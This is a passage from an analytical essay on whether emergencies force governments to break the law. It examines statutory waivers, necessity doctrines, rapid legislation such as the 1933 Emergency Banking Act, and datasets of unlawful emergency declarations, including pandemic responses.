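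Many emergencies require officials to set aside a rule that makes sense in normal times, and legislatures often write the exception in advance. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* notes that a vast number of American statutes let the president redirect funds or suspend laws, among other things, once an emergency is declared.

State governors have similar powers. In Texas, the governor may suspend a regulatory statute on how the state conducts its business if strict compliance would "prevent, hinder, or delay" action to cope with a disaster. That would cover a rule requiring thirty days of competitive bidding before the state can hire boats, but not the criminal code. Weiss (2021), in *Binding the Bound*, surveyed the emergency statutes of all fifty states and found that they leave nearly every substantive decision to the governor. The legislature has what he calls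 a "binary on/off switch," meaning that it can end the emergency but can't control individual measures. Weiss thinks this harms democratic legitimacy, and he may be right, but it also means that governors seldom lack the authority to act quickly.

Federal waivers are narrower and more technical. Section 1135 of the Social Security Act lets the health secretary waive certain conditions of Medicare, Medicaid and the children's health insurance programme. This requires two declarations, one by the president under the National Emergencies Act or the Stafford Act and one by the secretary under public health law, and the secretary must notify Congress at least two days before using the power. A hospital can then put patients in spaces that would normally fail federal standards and still get paid.

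The secretary can make such a waiver retroactive to the start of the emergency, so a hospital that broke a Medicare rule to make room for casualties may later be treated as having complied. This resembles ratification, except that Congress gave its approval years earlier. A single act can also involve several laws. Federal programmes normally pay only for doctors licensed in the state where they treat the patient. Section 1135 allows the secretary to waive that condition, but not the state's own licensing law. A doctor who comes from another state to help therefore still needs the state's permission.

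### Necessity as a rule of law

Where no statute provides an exception, a necessity doctrine sometimes does. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), the California Supreme Court decided a real version of Locke's house fire. During the San Francisco fire of December 1849, John Geary, the city's chief magistrate, had Pascal Surocco's house blown up to stop the flames from spreading. Surocco sued, saying he could have saved more of his goods if Geary had left the house alone. The court held that someone who destroys a building in good faith and under apparent necessity to save nearby buildings is not personally liable. It left compensation to the legislature.

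Under this rule, Geary's act was lawful, and a historian who recorded it as an official breaking the law to save a city would be mistaken. The rule protects only people who destroy property to stop a disaster, so it would not help an official who wanted to detain someone or open their letters.

Section 34 of the German criminal code is more general. An act is not unlawful if it averts a present danger to life, liberty, property or another legal interest that cannot be averted in any other way, the interest protected substantially outweighs the interest harmed, and the act is an appropriate means. Section 34 fully justifies the act, while a separate section excuses people whose acts remain wrongful. German lawyers disagree about whether the state can use section 34 as a source of power. Critics argue that parliament wrote it to decide whether a person has committed a crime, and that if officials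 could rely on it whenever no other statute authorized them to act, the requirement that the state have specific authority to infringe rights would mean very little.

Denmark's unwritten doctrine of "constitutional necessity" goes further than either of these and applies much less often. Nyborg, Klinge and colleagues (2020) write in *Covid-19 and Emergency laws in Denmark* that scholars and courts recognise the doctrine as part of the constitution, and that it can justify measures the written text forbids. The case law comes from the German occupation in the Second World War. The doctrine usually requires a very serious threat to the state and its institutions. Nyborg and colleagues think it debatable whether COVID-19 met this threshold, and the government did not invoke the doctrine.

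A flooded hospital would not meet the Danish threshold, however many patients were at risk. Danish officials would instead use the Emergency Preparedness Act, which lets authorities interfere with property and privacy in accidents and disasters. The Act covers local disasters and the doctrine covers threats to the state's existence. Officials must handle a danger in between, such as one that threatens thousands of lives but no institution, under ordinary legislation.

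### How fast legislatures have acted

If existing powers fall short, a legislature can sometimes fill the gap within a day. Here are five well-known examples.

| Statute | What prompted it | Time in the legislature | Did officials act first? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Emergency Banking Act | Bank runs across the country | One day, 9 March 1933 | Yes, three days earlier |
| UK Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1940 | The German advance through France | One day, 22 May 1940 | No |
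| Northern Ireland Act 1972 | A ruling that soldiers lacked legal powers | One night, 23–24 February 1972 | Yes, for months |
| German contact-ban law | The kidnapping of Hanns Martin Schleyer | Three days, 28–30 September 1977 | Yes, more than three weeks earlier |
| UK Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 | The threatened closure of two blast furnaces | One day, 12 April 2025 | No |

The 1940 statute is the most striking example. In a few hours, Parliament gave the government power to require people to place "themselves, their services and their property" at its disposal. Few wartime measures at home, if any, would have needed more. The steel case was smaller but also urgent, because a blast furnace that goes cold is very hard to restart, and ministers feared that the Chinese owners of British Steel would let the Scunthorpe furnaces run out of raw materials. DW reported that ministers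 recalled members from the Easter recess and that both Houses passed the bill on a Saturday. The *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* lets the business secretary direct how a steel company uses its plant and, if the company disobeys, enter by force and run it, where forced entry would otherwise have been trespass.

These examples show what legislatures can do, but not how often they do it. Statutes passed in a day are easy to remember, and the table leaves out bills that stalled during a crisis because they produced no statute to list. On 29 September 2008, with the financial system close to collapse, the US House of Representatives voted down a bank rescue. It passed a revised bill on 3 October. Four days is quick for a law of that size, but markets fell sharply in the meantime.

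The rules for passing laws quickly also vary. The Danish parliament normally spends 30 days on a bill and reads it three times, with at least two days between readings. It can skip the waiting periods if three quarters of those voting agree, and it did so for about 27 bills during the first months of the pandemic, according to Nyborg and colleagues. In a crisis that divided the country, just over a quarter of the votes could block the fast procedure.

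In three of the five cases, officials acted before the legislature did. In the Northern Irish case, British troops had been on the streets since August 1969, and regulations made under a Northern Irish statute gave soldiers powers to break up gatherings. On 23 February 1972, the High Court in Belfast quashed the convictions of John Hume, a local politician, and others who had refused a soldier's order to disperse. The court held that the Northern Irish parliament had no power to make laws about the armed forces, so the soldiers had lacked the authority they claimed. That night, Westminster passed a bill declaring that this limit on the Northern Irish parliament had never invalidated the soldiers' powers.

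Westminster fixed the problem in one night, and could have done so on any night in the previous two and a half years. The illegality of the orders was therefore avoidable, even if the soldiers were sure they were acting lawfully. More generally, when a legislature validates an act within hours, that is good evidence that it could have authorised the act beforehand, provided that it could have met and that the danger allowed a few hours' delay.

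The German contact ban is harder to classify. On 5 September 1977, the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, kidnapped Schleyer, the president of the German employers' federation, and demanded the release of imprisoned members. The authorities suspected that prisoners were directing the kidnappers through their lawyers. They cut the prisoners off from one another and from the outside world, including their lawyers, although the code of criminal procedure guaranteed access to counsel. They cited necessity under section 34 as the legal basis. On 23 September the Federal Court of Justice held that the reasoning behind that section was sufficient. The Bundestag then passed a statute allowing such bans, which came into force on 2 October, and the Constitutional Court upheld it the next year.

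The ban, though improvised, was lawful from the first day if the Federal Court of Justice was right. If the critics of section 34 are right, it was illegal for almost four weeks, and most of that time is difficult to excuse. Parliament needed only three days to pass the bill, so even with a week for drafting and recalling members, it could have authorised the ban by the middle of September. At most the first week or so of illegality could count as unavoidable, and only if cutting off the lawyers was justified at all. The case for acting without a statute weakened as the crisis went on, as Lazar's argument would predict.

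### The 1933 bank holiday

Franklin Roosevelt became president on Saturday, 4 March 1933, during a run on the banks. Depositors were withdrawing cash and gold, and most states had already closed their banks or limited withdrawals. In the early hours of Monday, 6 March, Roosevelt proclaimed a national bank holiday. Until Thursday, no bank could pay out deposits, make loans or do any other business without the Treasury's permission.

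No statute gave the president a general power to close banks. Roosevelt relied on section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, a wartime law that Congress had amended in 1918. The section let the president regulate or prohibit foreign exchange dealings and the "export, hoarding, melting, or earmarkings of gold or silver coin or bullion or currency". Roosevelt's proclamation quoted these words, then marked an omission with a row of asterisks. The omitted text included a passage on transfers of credit that made an exception for transactions carried out wholly within the United States.

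There were decent arguments for Roosevelt's reading. The text of Section 5(b) did not limit it to wartime. When Congress ended most of its war legislation in 1921, it expressly kept the Trading with the Enemy Act in force. And people who withdrew currency from banks to hide it at home were hoarding in the ordinary sense of the word.

There were also good arguments against it. The country was at peace, and a 1917 Congress worried about Germany had surely not meant to let a president stop Americans from cashing cheques at home. The exception for domestic credit suggests that Congress wanted to leave ordinary payments alone. Herbert Hoover, Roosevelt's predecessor, had considered using the same section in his last days in office. His attorney general thought the authority doubtful, and Hoover would not act without Roosevelt's support, which he did not get. Roosevelt's own attorney general, Homer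 Cummings, was satisfied with the authority.

Congress met on Thursday, 9 March. The House debated the Emergency Banking Act for about forty minutes, without printed copies for members, and Roosevelt signed it that evening. Its first section "approved and confirmed" everything the president and the Treasury secretary had done under section 5(b) since 4 March. Its second section rewrote 5(b) to apply in wartime or "during any other period of national emergency declared by the President". The new wording can be read as clearing up a doubt, or as an admission that the old text had not covered peacetime.

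The holiday's ban on exporting gold or paying it out to hoarders was close to the plain meaning of section 5(b). Its ban on all other banking business was a stretch, though the government could argue that nobody can prevent hoarding while banks hand out cash over the counter. A court could have taken that argument seriously, which is enough to make the holiday lawful improvisation, though only barely. If Roosevelt had closed the banks without citing any statute, or had cited an unrelated one, the same policy would have been extralegal.

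If a court had instead rejected the argument, the holiday would count as unavoidable illegality only if Roosevelt had no lawful substitute for those three days. Governors had already closed or restricted banks in most states, and they could have kept those orders in place until Thursday. The rules would have differed from state to state, but they would probably have been enough to hold off the run. The outgoing Congress had also been sitting until the morning of 4 March, so Hoover could have asked it for legislation while the banks were failing, though it was not inclined to help him. On balance, the most famous American example of acting first and legislating afterwards offers little support for the view that the emergency required breaking the law.

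A Senate investigation in the 1970s found four outdated emergencies still in effect, including Roosevelt's bank emergency. According to Becky Little's historical account, the investigation led Congress to pass the National Emergencies Act.

### When the powers fail

A legal power helps in an emergency only if the person who holds it uses it in time. In *Trump approves 80% of GOP disaster aid — and 60% for Democrats*, Lieb and Wildeman (2026) analysed federal disaster requests since 1989. In his second term, Trump has taken an average of a month and a half to approve a major disaster declaration, compared with less than two weeks under the presidents from George H. W. Bush to Obama. He had approved about 65 requests by July 2026 and denied more than two dozen. These delays are not built into the system, since decisions on fires usually take only a few hours, according to USAFacts. Such delays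 seldom force anyone to break the law, because governors can carry out rescues under state law and the federal money mostly pays for recovery. But where a standing power is the only lawful source of troops or boats, a slow or hostile official has the same effect as a gap in the statute.

Having many emergency powers can also encourage officials to assume that there is one for everything. When Trump's 30-day control of the police in Washington, D.C. was about to expire, he said he would declare a national emergency to keep it. Goitein points out that none of the 137 powers gives a president authority over that force. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, quotes Justice Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". Illegal acts of this kind come from overusing emergency law, and adding more powers would not obviously prevent them.

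Passing laws quickly also has drawbacks. The government published the steel bill less than two hours before the debate began, according to Ghazi in *Anything but Ironclad*. The Commons spent under three hours on it and the Lords under four. Members of the Lords proposed an expiry date and regular reports to Parliament, then withdrew them in return for ministers' promises. The act therefore has no expiry date, though even the Coronavirus Act of 2020 had one. Disobeying a minister's direction under the steel act is a crime, and Ghazi objects that Parliament does not review these directions, which effectively makes them laws.

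Finally, some laws provide for emergencies in which the legislature cannot meet. Section 23 of the Danish constitution lets the government issue provisional acts when parliament cannot convene, as long as the acts comply with the constitution and the government submits them to parliament as soon as it can meet. The Civil Contingencies Act provides for the recall of the British Parliament if it is away when ministers make emergency regulations under the act. Sinclair observes that the Coronavirus Act had no such provision, although Parliament went into early recess just after passing it.

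The worst case is an attack that kills or disables a large part of the legislature. In most American states, the governor can appoint a replacement senator, but the Constitution requires an election to fill a seat in the House. A 2005 law calls for special elections within 49 days if more than 100 House seats fall vacant. The surviving members could pass laws in the meantime, if they could reach each other and agree that they had a quorum. Until they did, the president would have only the powers Congress had already granted and whatever the Constitution allows.

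## Datasets of declared emergencies

Measuring how often governments follow the law in emergencies requires comparing each country's rules with what its government did. Bjørnskov and colleagues did this for 853 declared emergencies and classed 115 of them, or 13.5%, as unlawful. This is probably the closest figure to a worldwide rate of lawbreaking in emergencies, but it does not measure how often emergencies require governments to break the law.

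### What makes an emergency unlawful

The comparison is between a country's emergency constitution and its government's conduct. As the book *State of Emergency* defines it, an emergency is unconstitutional if the government did at least one of three things:

1. It declared the emergency without following the constitution's rules, for instance by skipping a required vote.
2. It went beyond the emergency provisions while the emergency was in force, for instance by suspending a right that the constitution protects even then.
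3. It kept the emergency going past the maximum length that the constitution allows.

For natural disasters, Bjørnskov and Voigt took emergency declarations from an updated version of a database that Emilie Hafner-Burton and colleagues built to study when states suspend their obligations under human rights treaties. For the pandemic, they coded declarations themselves from international news reports and required at least two independent sources for each.

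Judging whether a government acted legally is harder, because the coder has to know what the constitution required and what the government did over the following weeks or months. Public records show whether parliament held a required vote, but a secret detention may leave no record, so breaches committed during an emergency are probably undercounted, especially in countries without a free press.

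### Which emergencies were unlawful

More than one explanation could account for the higher rates that Bjørnskov and colleagues found in autocracies, and after political turmoil rather than natural disasters. The result about turmoil could be evidence that crises force governments to break the law, since a coup attempt can be faster and less familiar than a flood. But a coup also threatens the president's job, which gives him a reason to seize powers that he would not seize after a flood.

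The gap between autocracies and democracies is harder to explain by a need to break the law, because autocratic constitutions grant about as much emergency power as democratic ones. Autocrats may have faced worse emergencies, but they probably also had less to fear from breaking the rules.

A 2021 working version of the study analyses in more detail 97 emergencies that governments declared in response to domestic events. Unlawful emergencies were more common in countries that were in recession, had two parliamentary chambers, or had constitutions listing more grounds for an emergency. The last result counts against the view that governments break the law mainly because it gives them too little power. If that were so, unlawful emergencies should be most common where the constitution recognises few grounds. Bjørnskov and Voigt later found that permissive provisions were also associated with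 more unlawful behaviour during the pandemic.

I would be wrong to lean hard on 97 cases, though.

At the overall rate of 13.5%, only about 13 of them would be unlawful, and at twice that rate, about 26. These numbers are too small to separate the effect of a constitution's wording from other differences between countries. Governments with generous emergency clauses may also declare emergencies with less justification.

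The result about second chambers fits the opposite view better. In the published article, emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve the declaration. Locke would have expected this, since two chambers take longer to assemble and agree than one. But some of the effect may exist only because each added requirement is another rule a government can break. A chamber can also refuse approval, and a government that then declares an emergency anyway has broken the law mainly because of a disagreement rather than because legislatures are slow.

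### Why 13.5% is too high

An emergency that runs past its legal limit is the clearest case of avoidable illegality, because the government knew the deadline from the first day and usually had weeks to ask for an extension or propose a statute. The exceptions are when the legislature cannot meet, or when the danger outlasts a limit that nobody has the power to extend. A more common explanation is that the government prefers to keep its powers.

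Many breaches during an emergency are abuses. Bjørnskov and Voigt give the example of Rafael Trujillo, who became president of the Dominican Republic in 1930, shortly before a hurricane hit the country. The hurricane was a real emergency that did not require a dictatorship, but Trujillo used it as a pretext to seize bank accounts, levy emergency taxes and impose martial law, which helped him establish one that lasted for decades.

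Counting each emergency as a single unit adds to the problem. If a government responds lawfully to an earthquake but illegally closes an opposition newspaper in the same month, the whole emergency counts as unlawful.

If the coders caught every breach, governments had to violate their emergency constitutions in at most 13.5% of these declared emergencies. The true share depends on how many of the 115 violations were unavoidable, which nobody has coded. The shares in the left-hand column below are hypothetical.

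| Share of the 115 that were unavoidable | Number of emergencies | Share of all 853 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | about 6 | 0.7% |
| 20% | 23 | 2.7% |
| 50% | about 58 | 6.7% |
| 100% | 115 | 13.5% |

Given how many violations are likely to be overlong extensions or abuses, the upper rows seem more plausible than the lower ones.

### What the dataset leaves out

The ceiling applies only to constitutional violations in declared emergencies. Bjørnskov and Voigt leave out statutes because a government can change them quickly in an emergency, so they don't really bind it. This is true of many emergencies, but it assumes there is time to legislate. A mayor who violates a property statute by seizing boats two hours before a flood has broken the law, even if parliament could have amended the statute within days, and the data would not include her case.

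Governments also handle most disasters without declaring a state of emergency. *Emergencies* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) found that states of emergency were declared in only 23% of the country-years with natural disasters between 1990 and 2011. Some governments prefer decrees. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) notes that Argentina's president issued some 50 emergency decrees during the pandemic without declaring a state of emergency, and that India's government imposed its lockdown by decree. It suggests that past abuses had made formal states of emergency too unpopular in both countries. A dataset of declarations cannot include such emergencies.

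Including undeclared emergencies, which the dataset omits, would raise the rate only if they required governments to break the law more often than declared ones. For example, if 23 of the 853 declared emergencies required it, the rate would be 2.7%. If there were also 5,000 undeclared emergencies and 50 of them required it, the number of cases would rise from 23 to 73, but the overall rate would fall to about 1.2%. Secret operations against terrorists might require illegality more often than declared emergencies do, but undeclared floods are unlikely to.

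### How to code for unavoidable illegality

Researchers could get much closer to the relevant number by going back to the 115 unlawful emergencies and answering five more questions about each.

1. Which act was illegal, and which rule did it break?
2. Was the act justified, given what officials could have known at the time?
3. When did officials first have reason to act, and what was the last moment at which the act could still have worked?
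4. Between those two moments, could they have used a standing power, a quick statute or a defensible reading of existing law?
5. How much of the benefit would the best lawful option have achieved?

The second question would exclude most abuses, and the fourth would exclude most overlong extensions. The dates in the third question matter most, because without them a coder cannot tell a government that had two hours to act from one that had two months. Two lawyers who know the country should code each case separately and publish how often they disagreed. Tribunals split over Argentina's plea of necessity, which suggests that the lawyers would often disagree.

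That would correct the overcount. To find the missing cases, researchers would also need a sample of emergencies chosen by the harm they threatened, whether or not anyone declared them. They would then look for breaches of ordinary statutes, and for officials who obeyed the law while people died. Disaster databases make this feasible for floods and earthquakes. Coups and terrorist plots would be much harder to study, since governments control most of the evidence about them.

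### Do stronger emergency powers save lives?

Bjørnskov and Voigt's disaster study is a less direct test. If a lack of legal power often kept governments from saving people, countries whose constitutions grant more emergency power should lose fewer lives in disasters. Bjørnskov and Voigt expected this result, but found that those countries lost more lives.

They used an international disaster database and kept events that affected at least one in every thousand inhabitants. This gave them up to 1,511 observations, each covering one country in one year, from 122 countries. In simplified form, their model is:

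ln(killed) = α + β × ln(affected) + γ × (emergency powers) + controls + error

Bjørnskov and Voigt use the number of people affected as a proxy for the severity of a disaster. They control for population, land area, latitude, income, openness to trade, government spending, federalism, type of regime and the previous year's deaths. The model also allows for differences between years, between regions, and between common-law and civil-law countries. The two parts of their index of emergency powers, ease of declaration and powers gained, are entered separately.

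Deaths had no clear relationship with how easily a government could declare an emergency, but they were higher where declaring one gave the government more powers (coefficient 0.807, standard error 0.296). Since deaths are in logarithms, a rise of one standard deviation in the powers index (0.183) goes with about 16% more deaths (e^(0.807 × 0.183) ≈ 1.16), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 29%. The relationship remained when the mostly rich countries of the OECD were excluded, and it was strongest for floods and other water-related disasters.

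Testing the powers one at a time showed that the power to suspend rights accounted for the result. The power to dissolve parliament had no clear relationship with deaths. Neither did the combined measure of expropriation and censorship, which is the closest the index comes to a power to seize boats.

Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. In support, they report more conflict where constitutions grant more emergency power. They also say that human rights suffer more where emergencies are easy to declare, but the evidence for this is thin. For rights against torture, killing and similar abuses, the estimates are smaller than their standard errors.

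### Reverse causation and other explanations

Bjørnskov and Voigt tested whether deadly disasters lead countries to write stronger emergency powers into their constitutions. They compared each country's emergency provisions with the average share of its population that disasters affected, and found a correlation close to zero. Further tests also gave no sign that the risk of disaster shaped the constitution. Simple reverse causation, in which the deaths explain the powers, is therefore unlikely.

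A third factor could still explain both the emergency powers and the deaths. A state with weak building inspection, poor hospitals and a history of strongman rule might have a constitution that grants many emergency powers and also lose many people in earthquakes. Controlling for income and regime type removes some of this problem, but probably not all. Constitutions change slowly, so the study mostly compares different countries. Its model accounts for about 79% of the variation between countries but only 4% of the variation within them over time. Comparing the same country before and after it changed its emergency provisions would be more convincing.

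The number of people affected is also a weak measure of severity. Its coefficient is 0.083, so a disaster affecting ten times as many people is associated with only about 21% more deaths. The model must therefore treat disasters of very different deadliness as similar. Physical measures, such as earthquake strength or flood height, would be better and would not depend on governments' own reports.

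The most puzzling result is that declaring an emergency made no significant difference. Most of these powers are supposed to become available only after a declaration, so if using them caused the extra deaths, the deaths should be concentrated in declared emergencies. Bjørnskov and Voigt reply that governments may act as though an emergency were in force without declaring one, and that their estimates for declarations are imprecise. Both points are fair, but one would also expect this result if strong emergency clauses were mainly a marker of badly governed states.

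So the study is poor evidence that emergency powers increase deaths. It is somewhat better evidence that a shortage of constitutional power does not usually cause deaths in natural disasters, since a large benefit from extra powers would be hard to reconcile with these results. However, the model does not measure whether governments obeyed the law, so a government with few powers may have saved lives by exceeding them. It also leaves out statutes, which *Contracting for Catastrophe* (Voigt 2021) suggests governments use as a substitute, since countries without a constitutional emergency clause declare emergencies more often than countries with one.

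Evidence on terrorism points in a similar direction but is harder to interpret. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments became more repressive after declaring emergencies in response to terrorist attacks, and that countries under a state of emergency were more likely to suffer further attacks. Voigt suggests that repression may alienate people who would otherwise inform on a plot. But governments may also declare emergencies when they have good reason to expect another attack, which would produce the same pattern even if the emergency powers helped prevent attacks.

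### Emergencies and democratic decline

Whether an illegal act was justified depends partly on how it affects the political system afterwards. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020) studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Erosion here means a decline in a regime's democratic attributes, which can fall well short of dictatorship. The 75% is a relative increase, so if a democracy had a 4% chance of eroding in an ordinary year, it would have a 7% chance under a state of emergency.

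*When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), the first version of the paper, put the increase at 59%. Both versions cover the same number of democracies and the same years, so the difference presumably comes from changes in the analysis, and the exact size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The main difficulty is that emergencies may be a symptom of democratic decline as well as a cause, since a democracy that is already failing may be more likely to declare one. Leaders who plan to dismantle a democracy can use emergency powers to do so, and the violence that often accompanies a failing democracy gives them grounds to declare an emergency.

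Case studies help show how states of emergency can erode democracy. After a failed coup in July 2016, President Erdoğan of Turkey declared a state of emergency, which he used to detain thousands of people without trial, dismiss more than 100,000 public employees and change the constitution in the president's favour. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* examines Turkey alongside South Korea, India, Hungary and Venezuela, and finds a clear link between states of emergency and faster democratic erosion. These cases show that formal emergency powers can do serious damage, but five countries with such turbulent recent histories can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

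Lührmann and Rooney describe states of emergency as ideal tools for eroding democracy because they preserve an appearance of constitutional legitimacy. A leader who can get sweeping powers lawfully has little need to break the law, so a country can record no illegality while its democracy declines. This complicates the comparison between legal and illegal action, because the illegal action can be the less harmful one. If the only lawful way to save a hospital from a flood were to declare a national emergency and suspend civil rights, a mayor who illegally borrowed forty boats and admitted it the next morning might do less harm. Such cases are probably uncommon, since most legal systems offer something milder than a national emergency for a local flood. But a coder who asked only whether a lawful route existed would classify the mayor's act as avoidable and overlook the harm she prevented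 by not taking that route.

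## The pandemic: many governments facing one emergency at once

Covid-19 allowed a fairer comparison between governments than most emergencies do. Almost every government faced the same virus within a few weeks in early 2020, and most wanted to respond in similar ways, such as by closing businesses and keeping people at home. Bjørnskov and Voigt call this "akin to a natural experiment". Outbreaks still varied in size, but if one government locked down lawfully and its neighbour did so illegally, the virus is unlikely to be the reason. By contrast, when one country breaks its law during a coup and another obeys its law during a flood, nobody can tell whether the danger, the statutes or the people in charge made the difference.

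Italy declared a state of emergency first, on 31 January 2020. By 19 April, 98 governments had declared one, according to Verfassungsblog (2020), a website on constitutional law. By 10 May the number was 99, almost exactly half of the world's governments. idw, a German science news service, reported that the first wave brought as many declarations as the whole previous decade. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* puts the total for the pandemic at 125 or more.

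The other half relied on health statutes, decrees or new laws in the spring of 2020, and some imposed equally severe restrictions. India's lockdown, the largest of all, rested on orders under a 2005 disaster statute. A formal state of emergency was therefore seldom the only way to get the necessary powers. The Solomon Islands was an exception. *Emergency Law Responses and the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Houlihan and Underwood, 2021) reports that only a constitutional emergency gave its government the authority to close the borders, which it wanted to do before the country had any cases.

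Bjørnskov and Voigt studied why some governments declared an emergency and others did not. They found that a government was more likely to declare one on any given day if the constitution gave the executive more extra powers in an emergency. A rise of 0.1 in the part of their index that measures these powers more than doubled the odds (e^(8.148 × 0.1) ≈ 2.26). Doubling the number of confirmed infections also roughly doubled the odds (2^1.066 ≈ 2.09), which does not fit their conclusion that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant. They also conclude that governments were maximising their power, but the result about powers could have a more innocent explanation, since a government that wants a curfew has little reason to declare an emergency that would not let it impose one.

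### The legal basis for the first lockdowns

*The Bound Executive* (Ginsburg and Versteeg, 2020), a survey of 106 countries by two American law professors, is the main source on how governments justified their measures. For each country, it records the legal basis for the response, what the courts and the legislature did, and whether regional or local governments pushed back.

*States of Emergencies* (Versteeg and Ginsburg 2020) describes three main legal bases that governments used: a constitutional state of emergency, an existing statute on health or disasters, and a new emergency statute. The first two kinds of power existed before the pandemic, while most of the new statutes were fast-track legislation. Slightly more than half of the 106 governments cited ordinary legislation, although most of them could have declared a constitutional emergency. Most of the others declared one. A handful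 cited no legal basis at first, and some of those later got one from their legislatures, sometimes retroactively.

Some countries already had the laws they needed. South Korea had written legislation after earlier epidemics, including SARS and MERS, that covered the restrictions its government wanted. France had to improvise. The decree that confined people to their homes from 17 March cited "exceptional circumstances", a doctrine that French administrative courts developed during the First World War. Within a week, parliament passed a statute creating a new "state of health emergency". In England, lawyers disagreed about whether a 1984 act on disease control could support a national lockdown, and the Court of Appeal held in December 2020 that it could. The French and British governments both took legal risks, but each had an argument that a court could accept.

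If "a handful" means eight, under 8% of the governments in the survey began without citing any law. Even that would overstate how many had no lawful option. Houlihan and Underwood think the governments of Cambodia, South Sudan and Sri Lanka, which all used emergency powers without a clear basis, probably did so to avoid oversight. Sri Lanka's president had dissolved parliament for an election, and declaring a constitutional emergency would have meant recalling it, which the president had the power to do.

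Sudan comes closer to a case where the government could not have followed the law. It declared a health emergency under the constitution, which required the legislature to ratify the declaration. But the country was in transition from dictatorship and had no legislature yet, and it could not have formed one in time to vote. The transitional constitution did let the cabinet and the ruling council exercise the legislature's powers in a joint meeting, so the government may still have had a lawful way to ratify the declaration.

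The survey also misses some illegality, because it records which law a government cited but not whether that law covered everything the government did. New Zealand, for example, cited a valid health statute but imposed one rule that the statute did not support.

### Courts, legislatures and strong executives

Ginsburg and Versteeg tested the idea, which they associate with Schmitt, that nobody can effectively restrain the executive in a crisis. They found that courts were involved in the response in 41% of the countries (51% of democracies and 27% of other regimes). Judges checked whether governments had followed the procedure for invoking emergency powers, and they weighed restrictions on rights against the danger to health. In *COVID-19 and the Bound Executive*, Ginsburg and Versteeg add that courts supervised decisions to postpone elections. Legislatures questioned ministers and, in many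 countries, passed new laws.

Kosovo's Constitutional Court enforced the law without stopping the pandemic response. It ruled that the government could not restrict movement by decree because this required an act of the legislature, but it delayed the ruling's effect by about two weeks, which gave the other institutions time to find a lawful basis. In Brazil, several courts ordered lockdowns because they found that President Bolsonaro was violating the constitution by doing too little. The law there required more action than the president wanted to take, whereas arguments about emergencies usually assume that the law holds governments back.

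Other scholars saw much less restraint. Grogan (2022), in *COVID-19, The Rule of Law and Democracy*, drew on reports from 64 countries over the first 18 months and found that a worrying number of executives appeared to rule by decree while parliaments and courts lost influence. She criticises even admired governments such as Germany's, where federal and state leaders held discussions in private and then made regulations by executive decree. *The COVID-19 Outbreak in North Africa* found that executives gained strength in every government it examined in March and April 2020. Abiri and Guidi argue that judges reviewed lockdowns "incoherently and ineffectively". Weiss thinks so many people resisted emergency rules in America partly because governors made almost all of them.

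Some governments also took steps to avoid checks by parliaments or courts. Serbia's government banned gatherings of more than 100 people, then argued that the ban prevented parliament from meeting to confirm the state of emergency. Mauritius suspended its national assembly. Governments in El Salvador, Israel and Slovenia defied court rulings against their emergency measures or disputed that the rulings were valid.

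Bjørnskov and Voigt draw a gloomier conclusion than Ginsburg and Versteeg from the same wave of lawsuits. They argue that if a country's top court has to hear dozens of claims that the government exceeded its powers, the government must often be trying to do so. Both conclusions can be right, since a court can only stop an overreach that a government has attempted.

Executive dominance, however, is weak evidence of how often governments had to break the law. A minister who rules by decree under a broad statute may be acting lawfully even if parliament is barely involved, as with the German regulations. An executive that shut out its parliament to avoid a vote had a lawful procedure and chose not to use it. The evidence of executive dominance therefore undermines Ginsburg and Versteeg's optimism about checks and balances more than it undermines the view that lawful routes were available. It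 also gives a reason to expect hidden illegality, because courts cannot find violations while they are closed.

### Why unlawful emergencies were more common in democracies

During the pandemic, democracies were more likely than other governments to break the law, the reverse of the pattern in the 853 earlier declarations. Bjørnskov and Voigt also found that unlawful pandemic emergencies were more likely in countries with a better rule of law and in those with permissive emergency provisions.

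One possible reason is that democracies declared more emergencies, and only a government that declares one can break the rules for doing so. Bjørnskov and Voigt's earlier study of the first wave gives the probability of a declaration for countries grouped by whether they were above or below the median for emergency powers and for the power to govern by decree in normal times.

| Extra powers in an emergency | Ordinary decree powers | Democracies that declared | Autocracies that declared |
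| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | 79% | 18% |
| Low | High | 41% | 45% |
| High | Low | 79% | 57% |
| High | High | 60% | 20% |

The simple average rates of declaring an emergency are about 65% for democracies and 35% for autocracies. If there were 100 countries of each type and one declared emergency in five was unlawful in both groups, democracies would have 13 unlawful emergencies and autocracies 7. More frequent declarations can therefore explain a difference in the number of unlawful emergencies per country, but not a difference in the share of declarations that are unlawful.

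On 31 March 2020, Vietnam's prime minister ordered 15 days of national social distancing, which included a ban on public gatherings of more than two people. *Expectations and Vietnam's responses during COVID-19* quotes two constitutional scholars, Vũ Công Giao and Đào Trí Úc, who argued that the order restricted human rights without the state of emergency that the constitution requires. If they are right, the government broke the constitution's emergency provisions by not declaring an emergency, so a dataset of declared emergencies would omit this case.

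Stronger courts may also catch more violations. This would explain the otherwise strange finding that a better rule of law went with more recorded illegality, and it fits the higher share of democracies in which courts got involved. Independent courts matter more here than a formal right of review. In *Constitutional Courts in States of Emergency*, Gárdos-Orosz finds that the courts' performance varied considerably across the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia, even though all four constitutions keep constitutional review going during an emergency.

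But democracies also had stronger courts before the pandemic, and they still had fewer unlawful emergencies than autocracies. Detection can explain the reversal only if the pandemic increased scrutiny in democracies far more than earlier emergencies had. That is plausible, because lockdowns affected everybody, including lawyers who had time to sue, whereas a local flood gives few people a reason to. One test would be to count only the violations that anyone can see without a court ruling, such as a missed parliamentary vote or an expired deadline. If democracies still did worse than autocracies, detection could not be the main explanation.

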